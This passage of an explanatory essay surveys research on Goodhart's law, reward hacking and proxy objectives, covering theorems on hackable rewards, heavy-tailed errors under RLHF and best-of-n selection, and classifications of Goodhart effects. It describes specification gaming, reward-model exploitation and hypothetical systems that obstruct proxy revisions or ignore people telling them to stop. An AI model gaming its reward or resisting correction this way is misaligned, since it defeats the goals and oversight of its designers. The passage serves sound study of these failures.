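The other change is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the system may wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, because then the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. If the system never wastes resources, a designer can make steady progress by always choosing for the proxy the attributes that currently offer the largest gains. In the example, revenue and engagement would have been the right choice at the start, but the designer would have had to stop the system or change the proxy midway. She would need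 to know at every stage how much each attribute matters. The system would also have to move slowly enough for her to react, and it could not obstruct her revisions.

### When a proxy can never mislead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem needs scarce resources and, in practice, diminishing returns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped both assumptions and asked which proxies are safe to raise by any route. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the program does in each situation, and it may involve chance. If G(a) is the true reward that policy a earns on average and M(a) is the proxy reward, the proxy is *hackable* when two available policies a and b exist for which

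M(a) > M(b) but G(a) < G(b).

If there is no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*, and an improvement in the proxy can never make the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward hackable if a change in behavior can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic (worth 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). Ignoring differences in importance can cause the same problem. A reward of 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom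 (worth 2.5 together) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

In this example, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but not if it may also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

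Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same reward or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless the true reward is constant. A constant proxy gives the program nothing to learn from, and a proxy with the true ranking includes everything the designer wanted to leave out.

A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The true reward and the proxy are two such sums with different weights, and each rises fastest when the frequencies change in a particular direction. Random policies allow tiny adjustments to the frequencies in every direction. If the two rewards rise fastest in different directions, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. If the directions are the same, no such adjustment exists, and the two rewards rank policies identically.

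The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, which are the ones a competent program would choose, because small adjustments in every direction remain possible among the policies within any fixed distance of the top score. It also applies to policies that are almost, but not fully, deterministic.

The result is different when the program has only a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot did before it could act at random. There are then gaps between the policies, so a slightly wrong proxy may not reverse the order of any two. To find an unhackable proxy, Skalse and colleagues start from the true reward and gradually change its weights towards a reward that does reverse some pair. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and the reward at that point is unhackable but differs from the true one.

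*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result. The original theorem required only two policies that behave differently, but a proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them. The theorem also needs to require that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. The paper extends the definition to a program that plans with a faulty model of its surroundings. The faulty model can reverse the order of two policies even when the reward is perfect, and a short list of policies no longer guarantees that a safe and useful approximation exists.

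Even with the correction, the theorem for finite lists of policies guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. To recognize one, a designer would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable.

They also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever come across it, and the direction of the reversal doesn't matter. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because solving climate change would be very valuable but leave the dishes dirty, though nobody needs to worry that a robot will do this by accident. They suggest ignoring reversals that do little harm, or weighting each by how likely training is to find it. They also say that, up to 2022, some care had usually been enough to avoid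 reward hacking in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and the teacher in the table shows the difference. As she goes from 7 tested hours to 9, the value falls from 28 to 27, so the measure is hackable in the strict sense. But 27 is still better than her original 25, so under the looser definition it would take a bonus as strong as the one that moves her to 11 hours to produce hacking. The looser definition fits what most employers or designers would regard as failure,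 but if the base policy is poor, almost any result looks acceptable.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to put a lower limit on how much a designer must tell a system about what she wants. Their results concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. In one example, an AI system maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable system could loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator, and it would score very well on both measures until a catastrophic blackout.

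The designer could forbid this trick, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues express the difficulty in terms of *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the true and proxy rewards are unrelated. A designer who answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about her preferences supplies at most 1,000 bits, so the mutual information between her true reward and any proxy based only on those answers can't exceed 1,000 bits.

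They then compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Performance counts as catastrophic if it is below a threshold somewhere between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, a system that perfectly maximizes its proxy needs a proxy with at least this much information about the true reward:

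bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable system could, if it tried, bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal (plus an allowance for how much that value varies). D is large when safe outcomes are very rare. Dividing by p accounts for the need for alternatives, since any one safe outcome the designer names may turn out to be impossible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer has to identify about a million.

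Whether the answer is impractical depends entirely on these two quantities. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal is worth 0.01 (including the allowance) and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the software example. They say that specifying a single outcome (a complete record of future requests, data and logs) might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

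But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If half of all possible records were safe, a single bit would be enough to pick out a safe one, however long the records were. For D to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal would have to be zero to trillions of decimal places. The theorem therefore gives a way to calculate the burden, but doesn't establish that it is impossibly large.

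The theorem also makes a very strong assumption about generalization. It treats the reward of every outcome as independent of every other, so a system that learned that a blackout in one city is terrible would learn nothing about a blackout in the next. Human preferences about different outcomes are related, and people can convey a great deal about them with a general rule. Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The formula has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a given group.

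They argue that this chance might be no higher than before, and that generalization is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If a group instead contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the chance that at least one was possible would be 63%. The multiplier 1 ÷ p would then fall from a million to 1.6. Similar outcomes probably tend to be possible together, but not always, so the real figure should lie between these extremes, though the theorem doesn't determine where.

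The result also applies only to a system that maximizes a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues write that the result covers any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they note that companies usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns, and the deployed system isn't explicitly maximizing anything. They leave open whether it behaves as though it were. The theorem also wouldn't apply if a designer kept correcting the objective during use, since she wouldn't have to supply all the information in advance.

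Their companion result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns systems with limited capability. The system optimizes a proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from an untrained starting point, so weakening the penalty increases the optimization pressure. For any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that much information, and a level of pressure at which the system does better than an untrained one. This requires only that some policies that looked equally good beforehand are in fact better than others.

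To see why, suppose there are 1,000 policies whose true values nobody knows in advance. 500 are good and worth 0.6 each, 499 are mediocre and worth 0.4 each, and one is disastrous and worth −1. The proxy scores each good policy 1 and each mediocre one 0, but mistakenly scores the disastrous one 2. A random choice is worth 0.50 on average. In Marklund and colleagues' formula, a pressure of 2 raises this average to 0.56, because the system mostly shifts from mediocre policies to good ones and still rarely chooses the disastrous one. At a pressure of 5 the average falls to 0.23, and at 10 it falls to −0.96, because the system now chooses the disastrous policy almost every time.

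The theorem guarantees that a useful proxy exists, but not that weak pressure makes every proxy useful. If the proxy in the example had favoured the mediocre policies over the good ones, even the slightest pressure would have made things worse. The theorem also does not establish how large the gain will be or how much pressure is too much. In the example, calculating the true value at each step reveals the best level of pressure, but a designer who could do that for a real system would not need a proxy.

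## When pushing a measure higher harms the goal

In the example of the 1,000 policies, weak optimization pressure helped but strong pressure led to disaster, because the proxy badly overrated one policy. Most measures are instead slightly wrong about every option. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens as selection on such a measure becomes stricter. They found that the outcome depends more on how common the very largest errors are than on how large the errors usually are.

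### Correlation among the top scorers

Their model is

M = G + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy, a random error that is independent of the goal. They write ε for the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. The correlation between the measure and the goal across all options is then

ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + ε²)

A correlation of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of 0.14, so the errors are typically about a seventh as large as the differences between options.

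Now suppose someone keeps only the top fraction α of the options by M, such as the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation between M and G within this group changes as α shrinks. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to zero, and further selection is useless. In the *strong* form, it becomes negative, so the highest scorers in the group tend to be worse than the rest.

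Selecting the options that score highest on a measure can serve the goal even when the measure and the goal are less correlated among those options than overall. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed and the overall correlation is 0.7, the correlation within the top 1% of scores is only about 0.3, because those scores are so similar. Those options still average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the goal.

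### Three kinds of error

Suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and one option scores 10. Its error is 9 if it is worth 1, or 10 if it is worth 0. The odds that it is worth 1 depend on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

Normally distributed errors quickly become very rare as they get larger. With a standard deviation of 1, the odds that an option is good are 12 to 1 at a score of 3 and about 13,000 to 1 at a score of 10. With exponential errors, each extra unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor. If the errors average 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at any score above 1, so a higher score adds no information. With power-law errors, the probability of an error falls as a fixed power of its size. For the fourth power, the odds are 5 to 1 at a score of 3, 1.5 to 1 at 10 and 1.04 to 1 at 100. A score of 100 gives almost no information about the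 option's value because errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common.

The next table applies El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model to a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The overall correlation is 0.99 in every column. The power is 3.5, as in their plots. Each entry is the average value of the goal among the options kept.

| Options kept | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
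| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 14% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Top 5% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The columns look alike at the top 5% but differ under stronger selection. With normal errors, the goal keeps rising slowly towards its maximum. With exponential errors, the gain stops once the threshold for M passes 1, the highest possible value of the goal, and the correlation between M and the goal within the selected group is then exactly zero. With power-law errors, the goal eventually falls back towards 0.50, the value of a random choice.

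The correlation turns negative with power-law errors because the larger the error an option needs to pass, the further the error tends to exceed that minimum. In the example with the fourth power, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to reach a score of 10, and errors that large average 15. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, and errors of at least 9 average 13.5, so its score averages 14.5. Among the options that pass, the worthless ones therefore score higher on average.

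If the errors are independent of the goal, selecting for a high measure can't push the goal's average below where it started. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise. Whatever the threshold, an option with a higher G needs a smaller error to pass it, so it is at least as likely to pass. Selection therefore never favours the worse options overall, and pushing the measure higher can do harm only by losing an earlier gain.

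### How strict is too strict

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how small a fraction to select when errors are heavy-tailed, based on the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

For normal errors they give a very different threshold, exp(−1 ÷ (2ε²)), which is about 2 in 100 billion at a correlation of 0.99. Even at that threshold, the correlation within the selected group is about 0.7 and the goal is still rising.

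The rule for heavy tails is rough, and in the table it is too cautious. It sets the limit at the top 14%, but the goal peaks at around the top 3% or 4%, and selecting the top 1% does little harm. The rule can be much further off when the goal also follows a power law. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, ε is 1/256. The rule would therefore set the limit at the top 0.4%, but the harm begins only at about the top one in 4 million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1, because an extreme score is most likely to come from an extremely good option.

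With log-normal errors (whose logarithms are normally distributed), El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed that the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high as the measure increased, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if the goal is bounded and the errors are independent and log-normal, options with extreme scores are eventually worth no more than average, so any such recovery under these conditions must be temporary.

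### When the errors depend on the goal

The assumption that a measure's error is independent of the goal is convenient but often false. For example, an ambitious plan may be both more valuable and harder to judge than a modest one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption in two cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

In the first, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal with means of zero. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the discrepancy and c their covariance (positive if better options tend to be overrated), then for a high threshold m

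average goal of options scoring above m ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, each extra point on the measure adds 0.8 points to the goal. This falls to 0.71 if better options tend to be overrated (c = 0.25) and rises to 1 if they tend to be underrated (c = −0.25). The correlation among the top scorers still fades to zero, but the goal rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form of the law. They require the goal to vary more than the discrepancy, but the formula gives the same result whenever a + c is positive, which means that the measure and the goal are positively correlated to begin with.

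Majka and El-Mhamdi classify cases by where the goal ends up instead of by the correlation alone, so their labels differ from those of 2024. The independent normal case changes from weak to benign. A bounded goal with independent power-law errors changes from strong to weak, since the goal falls back to its average. They reserve "strong" for cases where pushing the measure higher drives the goal to its minimum.

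Their second case is strong in this sense. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the errors follow a power law overall but tend to be larger for options with a lower goal. Extreme scores therefore come from options worth almost nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that the goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, with errors that start at 1, the average goal is about 0.0001 if the power is 3 and 0.000001 if it is 4. But these averages cover groups of different sizes, since about one option in 10,000 passes the threshold when the power is 3 and one in a million when it is 4. If the decision maker keeps the top one in a million in both cases, the average goal is about 0.000001 in each. The link between low value and large errors harms the goal here, and a somewhat lighter tail does not prevent that.

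Such a link can make even normal errors harmful. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied a common way of using language models. The model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose that right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. With few answers the higher average matters most, so right answers usually win. With many answers the contest is between the most extreme scores on each side, and the more variable side wins. The changeover comes at roughly

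n = exp(d² ÷ (2s²))

where d is the difference between the two averages and s is the difference between the two standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this is about 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. As n grows without limit, the chance of receiving a right answer falls to zero, far below that of a random pick. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for goals with many possible values. When the errors are normal but their spread depends on the goal, options with extreme scores end up at whatever value of the goal has the widest errors.

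El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which selecting ever more strictly for high scores on the measure makes the average value of the goal fall without limit. The measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, but their tail is heavier where the goal is lower.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users produces heavy tails in practice. In their small simulation, a recommendation algorithm gradually shifts a user's tastes. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates this shift because it gives the user's original taste ten times its real weight. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the highest measure scored 61,099 but was really worth 986, while the best version was worth 56,539. The simulation shows how relying on a measure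 that is right about most versions can lead to choosing one of the worst. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard it as compelling evidence about real platforms, and they chose the size of the mistake themselves.

### A penalty on change can fail

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. They first train a *reward model* on people's preferences to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Because the scores are sometimes wrong, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed from those of the starting model. They hope the penalty keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, and that its scores for such answers are reliable.

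In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty offers no guarantee if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Raising the probability of some set of answers from q to p adds roughly p × ln(p ÷ q) to the KL divergence when p is small. A model can therefore occasionally produce answers with enormous errors and otherwise behave normally.

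Suppose the original model's chance of a reward error above t is 1 ÷ t³. A model that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15. One that produces errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also gains about 10 or more, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when the errors are larger and rarer. Almost all the answers stay the same, so their average quality barely changes. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, both models would have a KL divergence of about 10, because the original model would produce such large errors far more rarely.

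Kwa and colleagues call this result *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which the proxy can rise without limit while the goal stays no higher than it was at the start. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the goal to any level.

The catastrophic result shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which might let performance on the goal improve too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. A model that already earns a very high reward from rare, enormous errors could then increase its reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse and making those errors larger.

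Keeping the reward between fixed upper and lower limits prevents the catastrophe but can create a new discrepancy between the reward and the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If its designer limits the reward this way, the program gets no extra reward for gains above the upper limit and no extra penalty for losses below the lower one.

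Choosing the best of n answers is safer in this respect because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that, under its assumptions about the tail, this method avoids the severe catastrophe that KL-penalized training allows. But the power-law column of the table shows that strict selection can still erase the gains from selection.

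### Finding out which tail applies

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each, and used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence from the chat model of about 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

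This result is moderately reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text and measured M rather than the discrepancy. Light-tailed values of M usually imply that the discrepancy is light-tailed too, but they don't show whether it is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is, because earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimization, which a light-tailed, independent discrepancy can't explain.

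A direct test requires measuring the goal itself, at least for a sample. If someone can mark answers right or wrong, Gui and colleagues recommend taking the wrong answers and plotting, for each score, the logarithm of the fraction that score higher. The line eventually becomes straight if the errors have an exponential tail, bends downwards ever more steeply if the tail is lighter, and flattens out if the tail is heavy.

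The highest scores matter most, but few answers receive them. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in the top one in 100,000 of its scores. Someone who picks the best of 100 answers will meet the flaw about once in 1,000 attempts, and will probably conclude that the measure works. Someone who picks the best of 100,000 will meet it 63% of the time. Heavy-tailed errors that affect one answer in a million would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no finite sample can guarantee that it is safe to select from more answers than the sample contains. Even a tail that is known to be heavy may do no harm until the number of options is large. In their simulations, one of the milder heavy-tailed distributions caused no decline in choices among up to 512 options, although the theory guarantees a decline with enough options.

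Two other methods don't need marked answers, but they need stronger assumptions. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores, assume that the higher one belongs to the right answers, and estimate from them when to stop. This would mislead a user if a group of wrong answers had the highest average score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the tail of the scores separately for each question to study when to trust high scores. But a cluster of very high scores could mean either that many answers are excellent or that the reward model scores them too high.

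Gui and colleagues' own audit uses half of the marked answers to estimate how often the top-ranked ones are right, without having to identify the tail. If the top-ranked answers do worse than average, the audit sets a limit on n and uses the other half to test whether the limit helps. When they applied it to several real reward models, failures at the top were rare and occurred only in code generation.

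Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much broader conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that nobody can write down the full goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong form a plausible default because the discrepancy can grow in the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems. Growth in those directions makes very large errors possible, but the strong form also requires them to be common compared with very large values of the goal, or concentrated among bad options. An unknown tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. The argument also doesn't establish where the limit should be. Gui and colleagues' result suggests a more modest limit,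 which is to select no more strictly than somebody has already checked against the goal.

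## How the three ideas are related

The results on tails apply to a decision maker who selects among options that don't react. But the British banks did react, and the boat-racing program exploited the lagoon even though its score contained no random error. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) proposed a classification that covers all of these cases. They use the term "Goodhart effect" whenever optimization destroys the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy, and they describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

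### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism needs only random error:

M = G + noise

The optimizer's curse is a form of regression to the mean. The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, just as a pupil who comes top in one exam tends to do a little worse in the next. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but there is an exception when one option is so far ahead that no error could change which option ranks first.

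In the extremal mechanism, the relation between M and G is different at extreme values. In the simplest model, the discrepancy changes at a boundary a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a

G = M + y if M > a

A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings go with more damage than earlier readings would suggest. The same thing can happen without a sharp boundary if someone fits too simple a formula to a narrow range of data. Suppose M kilograms of fertilizer improve a plot's harvest by M − M²/100. A farmer who has never used more than 10 kilograms sees the benefit rise almost in proportion to the amount, since 10 kilograms bring a benefit of 9. But the benefit peaks at 25 with 50 kilograms and falls to zero at 100 kilograms.

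The causal mechanism operates when the decision maker's intervention changes the relation itself. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Even if the model is correct, enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. They also describe a teacher whose pupils take two tests. Suppose that each score is the sum of general test-taking skill, with a variance of 3, and knowledge specific to that test, with a variance of 1. The two scores have a correlation of 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the teacher trains every pupil to the same high level of test-taking skill, both sets of scores rise, but only the specific knowledge still varies, so the correlation falls to zero and one test no longer predicts who will do well on the other.

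Other people with their own goals drive the adversarial mechanism. Often the decision maker has given them a reason to act by rewarding the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story about a bounty on snakes. But an adversary doesn't need a reward. In another of their models, the decision maker selects on M = G + X, where G is her goal and X is irrelevant to it. Before she does, an agent who knows this selects options with a high value of A × X, where A is the agent's own goal. For example, a council might score proposals on quality plus polish, while the consultant who draws up the shortlist wants a friend's firm to get the work. He shortlists polished proposals that use the firm and rough ones that don't. The firm appears in about half of the shortlist, which looks fair, but the council's preference for polish then leads it to choose the friend's firm.

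### Where the three ideas fit

The optimizer's curse is the regressional mechanism applied to a choice between options. Goodhart's example is mainly causal, because the Bank of England based a reform on its equation, and the reform changed the relation the equation described. The banks had goals of their own, so the episode also meets the broad definition of the adversarial mechanism, but it fits neither of the detailed models. Nobody paid the banks to raise £M3, and they weren't trying to influence how the Bank used the figure. Manheim and Garrabrant note that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

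Specification gaming is harder to classify. In the boat race, the game counted every point correctly, its rules stayed the same and no rival wanted to spoil the result. The failure required only a gap between earning points and finishing the race, and a search that could find it. If the program was the researchers' tool for searching through strategies, the case is extremal, because points stopped rising with progress only at unusual extremes of play. If the program was an agent working for a reward, the case is a cobra effect. A program that altered its own score would be an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which they class as causal. The same ambiguity arises when a teacher changes pupils' grades, which they class as causal if the teacher is the decision maker and as adversarial if she works for one. The label therefore depends partly on whom an observer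 regards as the decision maker.

The theorems about tails cover selection but not intervention. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question for further work on formalising the law.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, combined Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse under the name *Goodhart's curse*. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on a reference site that covers AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), explains that a system searching for the highest value of M will tend to find options where M is above G, even if it is not designed to make G low. The optimizer's curse already implies this for random errors in an estimate. Yudkowsky adds that the search also finds mistakes in the definition of what is being estimated.

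The difference matters because better information removes only the random errors. In Arbital's example, designers define human values for an AI system as whatever human brains want, in some precisely defined sense. At first the system knows little about brains, so it learns from what people do and heeds their warnings. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that what brains want most, by that definition, is heroin. The system's estimate of its target is now exact, but the target is wrong. When people shout at it to stop, it learns nothing new about the target.

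Yudkowsky also doubts that shrinkage can protect a system that searches very widely, because the search will find flaws in the prior or in the assumed size of the errors. Suppose that true values have a variance of 4, and a decision maker applies the correct shrinkage formula but assumes that every estimate has an error variance of 1. She is right except about one option in a million, whose error variance is 10,000. If she compares ten options, she will meet such an option about once in 100,000 attempts. If she compares ten million, she will choose one about 99% of the time, and on average it will be worth almost nothing.

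Arbital says that nobody had worked out exactly when the curse applies, and gives a counterexample from Garrabrant. If M and G are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest M is still the best way to get a high G. The later theorems on tails and dependent errors partly answer the question of when the curse applies. Arbital also suggests that the relation is often lopsided. A system that maximized happiness would produce more smiles than usual, but one that maximized smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, which are worth nothing. A measure may therefore look well chosen because it rises whenever people pursue the goal, even though pursuing the measure would be disastrous.

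### Telling luck from gaming

Chance errors and gaming both leave the chosen option worse than its score, but they respond differently to simple checks:

| Check | Optimizer's curse | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the chosen option again, with fresh data | The score falls | The score stays high |
| Use a different measure of the same goal | The result agrees with the fresh score | The result is below the fresh score |
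| Shrink the original estimate | This corrects it on average | The gap remains |

Suppose an education authority gives 100 schools the same arithmetic test and rewards the school with the highest score. The average is 60 and the winner scores 80. The authority then gives the winner's pupils a second test with different questions of the same kind, and they score 72. Finally, it gives them an arithmetic exam in an unfamiliar format, marked on the same scale, and they score 64. The first 8 points of the drop were luck. The next 8 came from something that helps on this kind of test without making pupils better at arithmetic in general, such as drilling the usual question types.

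Shrinkage would have predicted the first drop. If 60% of the variance between schools' scores reflects lasting differences and 40% is chance, the adjusted estimate is 60 + 0.6 × (80 − 60) = 72. Shrinkage can't account for the rest of the drop to 64, because successful drilling is a lasting difference between schools, just like good teaching. The authority also needs both checks, because if it had compared the original 80 directly with the 64, it would have blamed drilling for all 16 points.

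Neither check is foolproof. If the school had seen the first paper in advance, its score would also fall on the new version, and the authority would mistake cheating for bad luck. The unfamiliar exam might be harder, so the authority should also give it to some schools that had nothing to gain from the original test. If those schools also score 8 points lower on it, the gap is not evidence of gaming. A held-out measure can't expose tricks that also work on it, so if the school had trained its pupils in general test-taking skills, they would do well on both tests and the authority would miss the gaming.

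### Shrinking a rule before people respond

Shrinking scores that people have already inflated does not reduce gaming. Shrinking a prediction rule before publishing it, however, also gives people less reason to inflate their scores. Charles Goodhart and the finance economist Christopher Hennessy study this second case in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They imagine a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest historical data and publishes it. The people she then assesses can alter their data at a cost, and each wants the most favorable prediction.

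Take a lender whose credit score rises by 2 points for every £1,000 in an applicant's account. An applicant can borrow from relatives to show an extra a thousand pounds, and the trouble of doing so is worth a²/2 points to her. Her net gain, 2a − a²/2, is largest when a is 2, so she borrows £2,000 and her score rises by 4 points. If the lender had given savings a weight of 1, she would have borrowed £1,000 and gained only 1 point. In general, with a weight of β and a cost of c × a²/2,

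inflation of the score = β² ÷ c

Hennessy and Goodhart call this inflation *Goodhart bias*. Halving the weight reduces the bias to a quarter. When the rule uses several facts about each person, all equally costly to alter, the bias is the sum of the squared weights divided by c. Ridge regression, which statisticians already use to stop a rule from fitting random quirks in past data, limits this sum. It therefore protects against both chance and manipulation. The protection is rough, because a rule with very small weights also barely reflects real differences between applicants.

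The lender can also correct the scores exactly. In the example, every applicant gains 4 points, which leaves their order unchanged, so the lender can subtract 4 from every score. The correction is different if the cost depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate, because those with more savings will then add more. Suppose the honest data support a weight of 2 and c equals 1. The lender should then publish a weight of 1. Every applicant will double the savings she shows, and the score will be exactly right.

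Both corrections restore accuracy, but applicants still waste effort on manipulation. In the first version, each applicant spends effort worth 2 points and gains nothing, but anyone who stayed honest would look 4 points worse than she is. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores this effort. Hennessy and Goodhart show that, for ridge regression, she will limit the weights less than a planner who counted it. Averaging two different rules reduces the wasted effort. If one rule gives a weight of 2 to savings and none to income, and the other does the reverse, the average gives each a weight of 1 and halves the effort.

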